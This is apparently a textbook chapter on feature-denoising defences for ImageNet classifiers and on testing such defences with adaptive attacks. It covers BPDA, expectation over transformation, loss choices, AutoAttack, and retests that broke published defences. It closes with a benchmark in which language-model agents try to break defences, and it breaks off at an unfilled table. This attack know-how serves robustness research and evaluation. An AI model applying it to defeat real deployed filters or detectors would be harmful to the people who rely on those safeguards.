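Feature denoising changes a network's design by inserting small filtering components between its existing layers. Adversarial training, which changes only the weights, then teaches the network to use them. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method and tested it on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, which is large for that dataset. Facebook AI's announcement of the work, *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness*, mentions using it to catch rule-breaking images that someone has altered to evade the company's detectors. That would be an origin-target attack, from "banned" to "allowed", although the experiments used random targets.

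### Noise in the feature maps

The method began with pictures of feature maps. Xie and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, trained on clean images, and used PGD to alter a photograph of a digital clock so that the network labelled it "space heater". In a feature map from the middle of the network, the clean photograph produced high values mostly around the informative parts of the picture, while the attacked one also produced them in many irrelevant areas. Other photographs showed the same pattern.

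The perturbation budget limits how much each pixel can change, but not how much the features can. Each layer works on the output of the layer before it, so a disturbance can grow through the network until the false activations outweigh the true ones. This is also a reason to filter features instead of pixels. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) describes how an ordinary pixel denoiser leaves small residues in the image, which later layers amplify.

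Xie and colleagues admit that they could see this noise but found it hard to measure. Adding a block and retraining the network tends to change the size and spread of all the network's features, so a lower noise measurement might only reflect rescaling. Their direct evidence is therefore a set of example images, including some in which a filter visibly cleans up the feature map. Xie and Yuille (2019) later added some numerical support in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They sampled 20 channels in the middle of a ResNet-152 and found that attacked images gave larger means and variances than clean ones. This fits the idea of extra activation, but an average over the whole map can't show whether the activation is in the wrong places.

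### How a block works

At each position $i$ in a layer's feature maps, the network holds one number per channel. Call this list of numbers $x_i$. A denoising block does three things with it:

1. A filter computes a smoothed list $y_i$ from the features at several positions.
2. A 1×1 convolution multiplies $y_i$ by a learned matrix $W$, which is the same at every position.
3. The block adds the result to the original features.

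The output is

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i.$$

The block's output has the same shape as its input, so a block fits between any two layers. Only the filter denoises, but it also removes useful detail, so the last step adds the input back (a residual connection) to keep the original features available. The matrix $W$ controls how much of the filtered version to mix in, and since its entries can be negative, the block can subtract filtered features as well as add them.

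The design comes from *Non-local Neural Networks* (Wang, Girshick and colleagues, 2017), which used a very similar block to connect distant parts of a video, such as a ball in one frame and the same ball several frames later. That block averages a learned transformation of the features, whereas Xie and colleagues average the features themselves, so each output channel of the filter is a smoothed copy of the matching input channel.

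A ResNet-152 has four main stages, called res2 to res5, and by default Xie and colleagues put one denoising block at the end of each. For a 224×224-pixel image, the feature maps at those points measure 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels respectively.

### The filters

Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of filter. **Non-local means** replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all the positions in the map, which together form the set $\mathcal{L}$:

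$$y_i = \frac{1}{S(x)} \sum_{j\in\mathcal{L}} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j.$$

The weight $f$ is larger when the features at positions $i$ and $j$ are more alike, and $S(x)$ is a scaling factor. There are two versions. The Gaussian version uses

$$f(x_i,x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad S(x)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{L}} f(x_i,x_j),$$

where $d$ is the number of channels and θ and φ are two learned 1×1 convolutions. Its weights are positive and sum to 1, so $y_i$ is a true average. The calculation is the same as self-attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer networks used for language. The dot-product version is simpler and has nothing to learn:

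$$f(x_i,x_j) = x_i^{\top}x_j, \qquad S(x)=N,$$

where $N$ is the number of positions. Its weights need not sum to 1, so it can enlarge or shrink features as well as blend them.

A **bilateral filter** uses the same weights but only looks at a small neighbourhood $\Omega(i)$, such as the 3×3 patch around the position:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{S(x)} \sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j.$$

The scaling factor now covers the patch instead of the whole map. A **mean filter** drops the similarity weights and averages the patch:

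$$y_i = \frac{1}{|\Omega(i)|}\sum_{j\in\Omega(i)} x_j.$$

A **median filter** takes the middle value in the patch, separately for each channel:

$$y_i = \mathrm{median}\{x_j : j\in\Omega(i)\}.$$

It is good at removing isolated extreme values, which barely affect a median.

Non-local means takes the most computation because it compares every position with every other. The 56×56 grid has 3,136 positions, which make almost ten million pairs, while the 7×7 grid has 2,401 pairs.

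### The dot-product filter by hand

Putting the dot-product weight into the formula and rearranging gives

$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (x_i^{\top}x_j)\,x_j = C x_i, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j x_j x_j^{\top}.$$

The outer product $x_j x_j^{\top}$ is a matrix of the products of every pair of channel values at position $j$. The filter averages these matrices over all positions and multiplies the features at each position by the average.

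Take a map with two channels and four positions. Three positions hold (2, 0), a pattern they share, and the fourth holds (0, 1), an isolated activation. Then

$$C = \frac{1}{4}\left[3\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The filter triples the shared pattern, from (2, 0) to (6, 0), and shrinks the isolated one to a quarter of its size, from (0, 1) to (0, 0.25). This raises the ratio of their magnitudes from 2 to 24.

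The other filters treat the same four positions quite differently. Here the neighbourhood covers all four, and the Gaussian version uses the features as they are, without learned changes:

| Filter | Output where the input is (2, 0) | Output where the input is (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | (6, 0) | (0, 0.25) |
| Gaussian | (1.96, 0.02) | (1.19, 0.40) |
| Mean | (1.5, 0.25) | (1.5, 0.25) |
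| Median | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The median filter removes the outlier completely, while the mean filter averages all the values together. The Gaussian version barely changes the shared pattern and moves the outlier towards it.

The block then adds the filtered features to the originals. If $W$ leaves the dot-product output unchanged, the results are (8, 0) and (0, 1.25). The isolated activation grows slightly but becomes much smaller relative to the shared one. To cancel it, the network would need to learn a weight of −4 for the second channel.

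The dot-product filter favours strong, widespread features, whether they are signal or noise. If an attacker's pattern filled three positions and the real object only one, the filter would triple the attacker's pattern. The attacker also has some control over $C$, because the network computes it from the attacked image. The filter can therefore help only if the earlier layers produce features in which the true content is the widespread part. Training the blocks and the other layers together on attacked images is meant to produce such features.

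### The training recipe

Xie and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with the following settings:

- The attack was targeted PGD with a budget of 16/255, in 30 steps of 1/255.
- Each image got a target class drawn at random.
- The attack started from the clean image in 20% of batches and from a random point within the budget in the other 80%.
- The weight updates used attacked images only.
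- Training ran for 110 epochs, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 35, 70 and 95.
- Label smoothing of 0.1 trained the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label.

Using thirty attack steps makes training take roughly 30 times as much computation as usual. The team spread the work over 128 GPUs, each handling 32 images at a time, for a total batch of 4,096. Without denoising blocks, a ResNet-101 took about 38 hours to train and a ResNet-152 took about 52 hours, or more than 6,600 GPU-hours.

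### White-box results

For the main test, Xie and colleagues attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the same budget, a random start and one random target per image. The attacker could compute gradients through the denoising blocks. They scored the models by robust accuracy, not by the share of attacks that missed their target.

| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
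| ResNet-101 | 49.7% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with four Gaussian non-local blocks | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The blocks raise accuracy by 3.2 percentage points against attacks of 10 steps, 3.8 against 100 and 3.4 against 2,000. Going from 101 layers to 152 adds about as much. The gain is well outside sampling error, which is around 0.2 points for each score on 50,000 images. It also holds against a much longer attack than the one used in training, and accuracy falls very little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Xie and colleagues also tried one-step, iterative and momentum versions of the fast gradient sign method, and found PGD the strongest.

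Because the targets are random, these scores are probably better than they would be under an untargeted attack. They also give little information about any particular pair of classes. Each ImageNet class has 50 validation images, so the test covers at most 50 of the 999 possible targets for each origin class, usually with only one image per target. Independent researchers have since retested the method under harder conditions.

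### What training contributed

The best earlier result that Xie and colleagues compared with was 27.9% accuracy against a 10-step attack. It used adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its attacked version. When Facebook AI announced the new method, it compared the method's 55.7% with that 27.9%, which makes the improvement look like a doubling.

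Only 3.2 points of that 27.8-point improvement came from the blocks. The plain ResNet-152 already scored 52.5%, so the other 24.6 points came from the training recipe, the different network and other changes in the set-up. The older figure was also a weak baseline, since Xie and Yuille's reproduction of logit pairing with its original settings was only 2.1% accurate against a 2,000-step attack.

Xie and Yuille used the same training code without denoising blocks and changed one part at a time, so the blocks can be compared with other ways of improving the same network. The last row below is the denoising network from the earlier paper.

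| Network and training | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, clean and attacked images mixed | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152, attacked images only | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| The same, with consistent normalisation | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| The same, with a batch of 2,048 as well | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-638, consistent normalisation | 57.2% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks | 55.7% | 42.6% |

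Removing clean images from training had by far the largest effect, raising accuracy against the long attack by more than 18 points, but it lowered accuracy against the short attack. The mixed-image network would have ranked above the denoising network in a 10-step test, even though it was only about half as robust against 2,000 steps. For this reason, any comparison that stops at 10 steps, including the well-known 55.7% result, deserves some suspicion.

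Xie and Yuille attribute the mixed-image network's lower accuracy under attack to batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales each channel using its mean and variance. Clean and attacked images have different means and variances, so a network trained on both gets statistics that suit neither. When they kept separate statistics for each kind, the network's accuracy recovered to 38.3% against a 2,000-step attack, provided it used the statistics for attacked images at test time.

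The "consistent normalisation" in the table is a smaller fix to the same component. Batch normalisation normally uses the current batch's statistics during training and long-run averages during testing. Xie and Yuille switched to the long-run averages for the last ten epochs of training. This required no extra computation and added 3.0 points, almost as much as the four denoising blocks. Adjusting the batch size as well put the plain network slightly ahead of the denoising one. They did not try these changes together with the blocks, so the gains might add up or overlap.

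The length of the training attack affected robustness less than the compute it requires would suggest. When training used only attacked images, cutting the attack from 30 steps to 5 larger ones lowered accuracy against a 2,000-step attack by 3.3 points. A defender with limited compute could use the shorter attack and lose about as much robustness as the denoising blocks add.

### Taking the block apart

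A block adds weights as well as a filter, and the extra weights alone might explain the improvement. The four 1×1 convolutions add about 5.6 million weights. To test this, Xie and colleagues built a "null" block, which keeps the 1×1 convolution and the addition but has no filter. They also tried adding four ordinary residual (bottleneck) blocks, which turns a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-164.

Under white-box attacks of up to 100 steps, every denoising filter tested beat the plain network, the null blocks and the extra bottleneck blocks. The null block is an especially good control for the mean, median and dot-product filters because it has exactly the same number of weights. The Gaussian version has extra weights, in θ and φ, but scored only marginally higher than the dot-product version. So extra weights alone can't explain the filters' benefit.

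Removing other parts of the block did more damage than removing the filter. These are the results for the Gaussian non-local version:

| Version | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | 55.7% | 45.5% |
| Without the 1×1 convolution | 52.1% | 36.8% |
| Without the addition | training failed | training failed |
| No block at all | 52.5% | 41.7% |

Without the 1×1 convolution, the network adds the filtered features at full strength, and its accuracy against a 100-step attack is nearly five percentage points lower than that of a network with no denoising blocks. Without the residual connection, only the filtered features get through, and the training loss never falls. Filtering alone is harmful here, and it helps only when the network can learn how much of it to use.

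Xie and colleagues report repeated training runs only for networks trained on clean images. Those runs differed by less than 0.1 points, but results may well vary more with adversarial training. A gain of three or four points is probably real, but a half-point difference between filters is weak evidence that one is better.

### Black-box tests and the 2018 competition

For a black-box test, Xie and colleagues used the five best attacks from the 2017 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defences (CAAD), whose code is public. They allowed a budget of 32/255, twice the budget in training, and scored the networks by an all-or-nothing rule that counts an image only if the network classifies all five attacked versions correctly.

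| Network | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 defence competition | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152 | 43.1% |
| With four null blocks | 44.1% |
| With four local-filter blocks (mean, median or bilateral) | 43.6% to 44.4% |
| With four dot-product non-local blocks | 46.2% |
| With four Gaussian non-local blocks | 46.4% |
| With Gaussian non-local blocks after every residual block | 49.5% |

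Adversarial training again accounts for most of the score. The 2017 winner filtered the pixels before classifying the image, and it failed mainly because of two of the five attacks. Without those two it would have scored 13.4%, still far below the plain ResNet-152.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the local filters did not convincingly beat the null block. The non-local filters beat it by about two points. This weakens the idea that smoothing away noise is what helps, because mean and median filters are standard ways to do that. Perhaps it matters more that a non-local block lets distant parts of the image influence one another, which was its purpose in video. When Wang and colleagues compared weighting formulas for their video networks, the choice made almost no difference, and they concluded that the long-range connections were probably responsible for the improvement. However, local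 filters did beat the null block in the white-box results, which supports the smoothing explanation.

Putting a denoising block after every residual block gave the best score, 6.4 points above the plain network. To keep the computation manageable, the team shrank the map that each position is compared with by keeping only the largest value in every 2×2 square, which cuts the number of comparisons to a quarter.

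A joint team from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University used the same approach to win the defence track of CAAD 2018, a competition hosted by the security contest GeekPwn (GeekPwn, 2018). Under the all-or-nothing rule, its network correctly classified 50.6% of a secret set of images against 48 attacks from other competitors, again with a budget of 32/255. The runner-up scored 40.8%, the third-placed team 8.6%, and everyone else less than 4%.

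Sharma and colleagues, who came third in the defence track, won both attack tracks. For untargeted attacks, they took a trained network that generates perturbations and doubled the size of those perturbations. In their own tests, this attack fooled the 2017 winning defence on all 1,000 images. The 2018 winning defence got credit for an image only if it resisted this attack and all the others.

But the competition also restricted the attackers. They could not see the defences, so they had to craft images using other models and rely on those images fooling the defences too. Each attack had to process 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds on one GPU. Sharma and colleagues calculated that this left time for no more than ten steps of their targeted attack, since each step had to compute gradients through several networks. Outside the competition, an attacker with only a few images and several hours could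 run far more steps.

The competition result is also weak evidence for the effect of the blocks alone, because the winning network used a different design, ResNeXt-101, and the team reported no version of it without blocks. The winner did best against attacks from unknown opponents, but Xie and colleagues also tested it with white-box attacks, which give the attacker full access to the network. It scored 56.0% against 10-step attacks but only 40.4% against 100-step attacks. The plain ResNet-152 scored higher against 100 steps, at 41.7%, even though the winner had a denoising block after every residual block. Xie and colleagues note that the winner had slightly different training settings.

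### Clean accuracy

Denoising blocks recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Xie and colleagues measured both networks on unmodified validation images after each kind of training:

| Network | Trained on clean images | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.91% | 62.32% |
| With four Gaussian non-local blocks | 79.08% | 65.30% |

With ordinary training, none of the block variants tested changed clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The blocks raised clean accuracy by almost three points with adversarial training, but it was still nearly 14 points lower than with ordinary training.

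This makes the robustness gain harder to interpret. Against 2,000 attack steps, the plain network's robust accuracy was 62.9% of its clean accuracy (39.2 divided by 62.32). If the blocks had raised clean accuracy but left that proportion unchanged, robust accuracy would have risen to about 41.1%, rather than the actual 42.6%. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the 3.4-point gain comes from better image classification in general, and the rest from greater resistance to the attack.

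Xie and colleagues argue that the blocks help only in adversarial settings because feature noise appears only when the network classifies attacked images. That explains why the blocks do nothing after ordinary training, but it doesn't directly explain why they improve an adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images, which contain no such noise. The filters may do some of the work of resisting attacks, leaving the other layers freer to recognise objects. Or an ordinary ResNet-152 may be too small for adversarial training, and the blocks make it more capable. Xie and Yuille found that adding layers also improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images. A ResNet-338 with consistent normalisation reached 65.4% on clean images and 44.6% against a 2,000-step attack. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the four extra bottleneck blocks also made the network larger but helped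 less under white-box attack than any of the filters did.

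## Testing a defence with adaptive attacks

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, since a better one might have succeeded. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper limit on the true figure. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because defenders have to show that no attack works but can only try some of them. Formal verification avoids this problem, though it is much harder for large networks than for the small digit classifiers described earlier.

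Without a proof that a defence works, the best evidence comes from having someone who knows exactly how it works try hard to break it. An adaptive attack is one designed with that knowledge. Carlini and colleagues regard testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a bare minimum. Running the best existing attacks at their default settings isn't enough either, because their designers tuned and tested them only on older defences. Once a defence is finished, its designers should act as attackers, work out why known attacks might fail against it, and fix those attacks.

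### Attack the whole system

The evaluator needs a version of the complete defence, including its filters, that turns an image into class scores and supplies gradients. The evaluator then runs a single-step attack to check whether following the gradient lowers accuracy, and runs PGD after that. Denoising blocks cause little difficulty because standard software can calculate gradients through their multiplications, averages and medians. Gradients are harder to calculate for defences that round or compress their input.

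Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD never moves from its starting point. The image may still be easy to attack, because raising a value from 47 to 49 moves the rounded value from 32 to 64. To get a usable gradient, the evaluator keeps the rounding when computing the class scores but treats the rounded value as equal to the original when computing the gradient. Rounding moves a value by at most 16, so this substitute gradient usually points in a useful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the method in 2018 as "backward pass differentiable approximation".

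Other defences add new random noise to the image on each run, so the gradient changes between runs, and an attack step that works against one draw of the noise may fail against another. The evaluator corrects for this by averaging the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. With 100 draws per step, a 400-step attack requires 40,000 gradient calculations per image.

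The attacker knows how a defence generates its noise but can't predict the random values it will use. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret like this if the defender can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. Freshly drawn noise meets both conditions, but a fixed secret vector added to the network's output fails the second because an attacker could find it by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

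### Run the attack until accuracy stops falling

The next step is to give PGD more steps and more random restarts until robust accuracy levels off. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the step size, loss and optimiser with a single restart, then using the remaining computation for more restarts. The most common settings are a fixed step of about a tenth of the perturbation budget, the sign of the gradient and the cross-entropy loss. In a year of testing, Gowal and colleagues never found a dataset or model for which these settings were the best. They usually start with larger steps and shrink them during the attack. AutoPGD, a widely used variant by Croce and Hein, automates this by starting with a step of twice the perturbation budget and halving it when progress stalls.

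More restarts can lower the accuracy measured under attack. The public leaderboard for the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues listed 89.62% accuracy under 50 restarts of 100-step PGD. Gowal and colleagues lowered this to 89.03% by tuning the attack, and to 88.21% with 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps.

However, a flat curve shows only that this attack has stopped improving. On CIFAR-10, extra restarts of ordinary PGD soon stopped helping, but a different attack that used one restart per wrong class found more errors than PGD did with hundreds. For some images, very few random starting points lead to a misclassification, so repeating the same search is a poor way to find an error.

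### Look for masked gradients

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly. A black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box one, and Li and colleagues spotted the unstable TRADES models because one did. A single-step attack shouldn't beat a many-step one. Robust accuracy should also fall to 0% as the perturbation budget grows, because at 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other picture. If the model still classifies 20% of images correctly under PGD at that budget, something is wrong with the attack.

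Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used two more tests on a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image. (This Zhang is not the first author of TRADES.) They first plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice of the space around an image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random direction. The surface was so spiky that gradient steps were unlikely to find an adversarial example. Most of the spikes disappeared when they kept the noise fixed, so the defence's randomness was causing them.

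The second was a unit test for the attack, which Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed. The evaluator replaces the network's final layer with one trained so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to test the defence. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time.

### Change the loss

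PGD needs a loss to climb, and cross-entropy can fail on very confident networks. A common alternative is the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max_{j\neq y} z_j - z_y.$$

Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) also divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, written $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{j\neq y}z_j}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

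Both losses become positive when the network makes a mistake. Suppose two networks differ only in that the second multiplies every logit by 100. They always output the same label, but the losses behave differently:

| Logits (correct class first) | Probability of correct class | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 4 | 95.0% | −3 | −0.5 |
| 1,000, 700, 400 | 100% after rounding | −300 | −0.5 |

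In the second network, the probability of an error is about $e^{-300}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The cross-entropy gradient is then also zero, so the attack can no longer update the image. The margin loss still has a gradient, but its size depends on the scale of the logits, which can also cause problems. The DLR loss removes this dependence.

No single loss is best for every network. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, switched between losses during a single attack and beat the single-loss versions on all 25 defended models they tested. They also explain that, with all three losses, when one logit's gradient is much larger than another's, it can determine the attack's direction by itself, and that direction may be a poor one.

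### Try each wrong class separately

The margin loss may direct the attack toward a wrong class that it can't reach, as in the earlier three-class example. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack instead runs PGD once for each wrong class $t$, using the loss $z_t - z_y$. Although each run has a target class, the attack is untargeted because it succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label.

They prove that if a network is exactly linear within the budget, one run per wrong class always finds the worst case. Adversarially trained networks are often close to linear over such short distances. Gowal and colleagues compared the attack in 2019 with tuned PGD, using the same amount of computation for both:

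| Model and budget | Leaderboard's PGD figure | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, digits, 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.21% | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 56.53% | 53.70% | 53.07% |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted was a stronger attack than ordinary PGD. Alternating it with the margin loss lowered the second model's accuracy slightly further, to 44.03%. On digits, where the network is much less linear, ordinary PGD did better because it could use all its restarts on one loss. Careful tuning also matters, since ordinary PGD accounts for 2.8 of the 3.5 points by which the TRADES score fell.

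ImageNet has 999 wrong classes per image, so trying them all is often impractical. Gowal and colleagues limited the attack to the wrong classes with the highest logits, and on three ImageNet models two classes were enough to beat PGD. An evaluator concerned about one origin-target pair can't limit the attack this way, because the attacker's target may not be among those classes.

### Attack the inner layers

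The attacks so far use only the network's final output, but a defence may make that output hard to attack while its inner features remain vulnerable. Yu, Gao and Xu, in *LAFEAT*, use those features to guide the attack. Their method works in four steps:

1. It freezes the defended network and trains a small classifier on the features that each inner block produces.
2. It picks the block whose classifier gives the most useful gradients, which is usually the second-to-last one.
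3. It runs a PGD-like attack on a weighted mixture of that classifier's logits and the network's own, trying several weights. Whenever the inner classifier is wrong, the attack uses only the network's own logits.
4. It tests the resulting images on the original network.

Yu and colleagues tested every combination of four parts of their attack, and adding the inner features always lowered the defences' accuracy the most. The method is therefore well suited to testing feature filters, since the evaluator can place a classifier before or after each filter to see whether the filter blocks the attack.

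### Add an attack without gradients

If gradients mislead every white-box attack, a search that doesn't use them may still succeed. Square, for example, changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the network closer to an error. It is one of the four parts of AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020:

- AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss, which is untargeted.
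- AutoPGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, also in a targeted version.
- Square, which is untargeted and needs only the network's scores.

In the standard version of AutoAttack, the two targeted parts try as targets the nine wrong classes that the network ranks highest. Any wrong label counts as a success, even for these parts.

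AutoAttack needs no tuning and lets researchers compare defences on equal terms. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it for its rankings. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that isn't adapted to any particular defence, so it should be run before an adaptive attack, not instead of one.

### Keep the worst result for each image

A real attacker needs only one attack to work. The evaluator should therefore count an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Here are invented results for ten images, where ✓ means the label is still correct and image 10 was wrong before any attack:

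| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| MultiTargeted | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 50% |
| Square | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 70% |
| Worst case | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 30% |

The right accuracy to report is 30%, rather than the 60% average over the three attacks or the 50% left by the strongest single attack. Only Square fools the network on image 3, although it looks like the weakest attack. Square has no access to gradients, so this suggests that the other two attacks fail on that image because the gradients are misleading.

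When the individual attacks are strong, combining them changes little. For the TRADES model, taking the worst case over PGD, MultiTargeted and a mixture of the two gave an accuracy of 53.05%, compared with 53.07% for MultiTargeted alone. A large gap like the one in the table means each attack misses many errors, and a fourth attack would probably find more.

Randomised defences need extra care, because they may label the same image differently each time. Taking the worst of many runs would count some chance errors as successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests ten times and reported the average. They also attacked images that the defence had already got wrong, since it might get them right on the next try.

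### How defences have fared

Most published defences fail when someone tests them properly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Researchers usually break defences in batches, because few people consider breaking a single one a research contribution. Carlini and Wagner broke ten in 2017; Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight in 2018; Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020; and Croce and colleagues broke nine in 2022. The 2018 paper showed that many defences relied on misleading gradients and explained how to get round them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that researchers could now break defences by carefully applying known ideas, without needing new ones.

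Yu and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 defences with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031. These five show how widely the results varied, with AutoAttack scores as of November 2020:

| Defence | Clean | Claimed robust accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.94% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.67% | 79.83% | 40.22% | 39.77% |
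| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 69.01% | 36.64% | 35.94% |
| Stylized adversarial defence | 93.29% | 78.68% | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.09% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 77.68% | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.21% |

TRADES was 3.5 points less robust than claimed, while manifold regularisation had almost no robustness. For the last two defences, 100-step PGD reproduced the claimed figures exactly, so checking them with that attack would not have revealed a problem. AutoAttack caused nearly all of the drop in scores, and LAFEAT lowered them by at most another 2.4 points.

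Training on attacked images didn't guarantee robustness either. Feature scattering trains on images altered to change the network's features as much as possible, rather than to raise the loss on the correct label, and it lost more than 24 points of its claimed robustness.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues retested "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence that had seemed more promising than most. Its designers, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, gave the network noisy copies of each image at several resolutions and took predictions from several of its layers. A rule called CrossMax rescales these predictions and uses the third-highest score for each class instead of the average. The defence had high clean accuracy without adversarial training, and it did well under AutoAttack. When an attacker altered a blank image to raise its "cat" score, the result had cat-like features, which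 people often take as a sign of robustness.

Zhang and colleagues broke it with existing methods, adding them one at a time. The budget was 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
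| The same, with more averaging, a margin loss and other tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Worst case of this and an adapted AutoPGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attacker creates adversarial images using a simplified copy of the defence, then submits them to the real defence. Replacing CrossMax in the copy had the largest effect on CIFAR-10 accuracy. The resulting images worked better against the real defence than images created on it directly, so CrossMax had been making adversarial examples harder to find rather than removing them.

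These figures come from 100 test images per dataset, so they could be off by several points, but an error of that size is small compared with a fall of 51 points. They apply only to the version without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported higher scores for larger models and for a version with adversarial training, but had not released those models.

Fort discovered a serious bug in the original retest code that let the attack exceed its budget tenfold. The figures above come from the corrected version. To prevent such errors, Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and use a separate program to test them on the original defence. Anyone who reports breaking a defence should do the same, since an attack outside the stated budget doesn't refute the claim made for that defence.

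### Testing many budgets at once

Robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, but a score at 8/255 doesn't show how much higher it is at 4/255 or how much lower at 12/255. Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, so one run gives robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest successful changes for four images are 1, 3, 6 and 10 out of 255, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 2/255, 50% at 4/255 and 25% at 8/255.

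In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several such attacks and chose how much computation to give each. They selected the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With a limit on the change to each pixel and 12,000 passes through the network per image, their method matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models when they compared whole curves. At the standard budget alone, it did so on only 5, and AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack also needed fewer than 6,700 passes on every model.

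The main benefit is therefore the extra information. When Scionis and colleagues varied the per-pixel budget on ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking. The curves also let an evaluator reject a weak defence with little computation. If a short attack already puts the defence's curve below that of an established one, more computation can only lower it further. However, Scionis and colleagues warn that their collection can't properly test defences with masked gradients, because every attack in it uses gradients.

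### Automated attackers

AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can do the skilled work of breaking defences. To collect the defences, Carlini and colleagues filtered 612,495 research papers down to 46 whose code they could run, yielding 51 implementations. They added 24 simpler versions of known defences from a self-study course. An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images within the perturbation budget. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

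A defence that counts as broken under that rule isn't always worthless. In the LAFEAT tests, MMA training kept 39.74% accuracy under attack, compared with 83.28% on clean images. It would narrowly count as broken, while a defence with 46% robust accuracy and 90% clean accuracy would not.

The agents' success rates rose between the March 2025 preprint and the July 2025 conference version, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added a newer model and a combined result for several agents:

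| Attacker | Version | Real-world defences broken | Exercise-style defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
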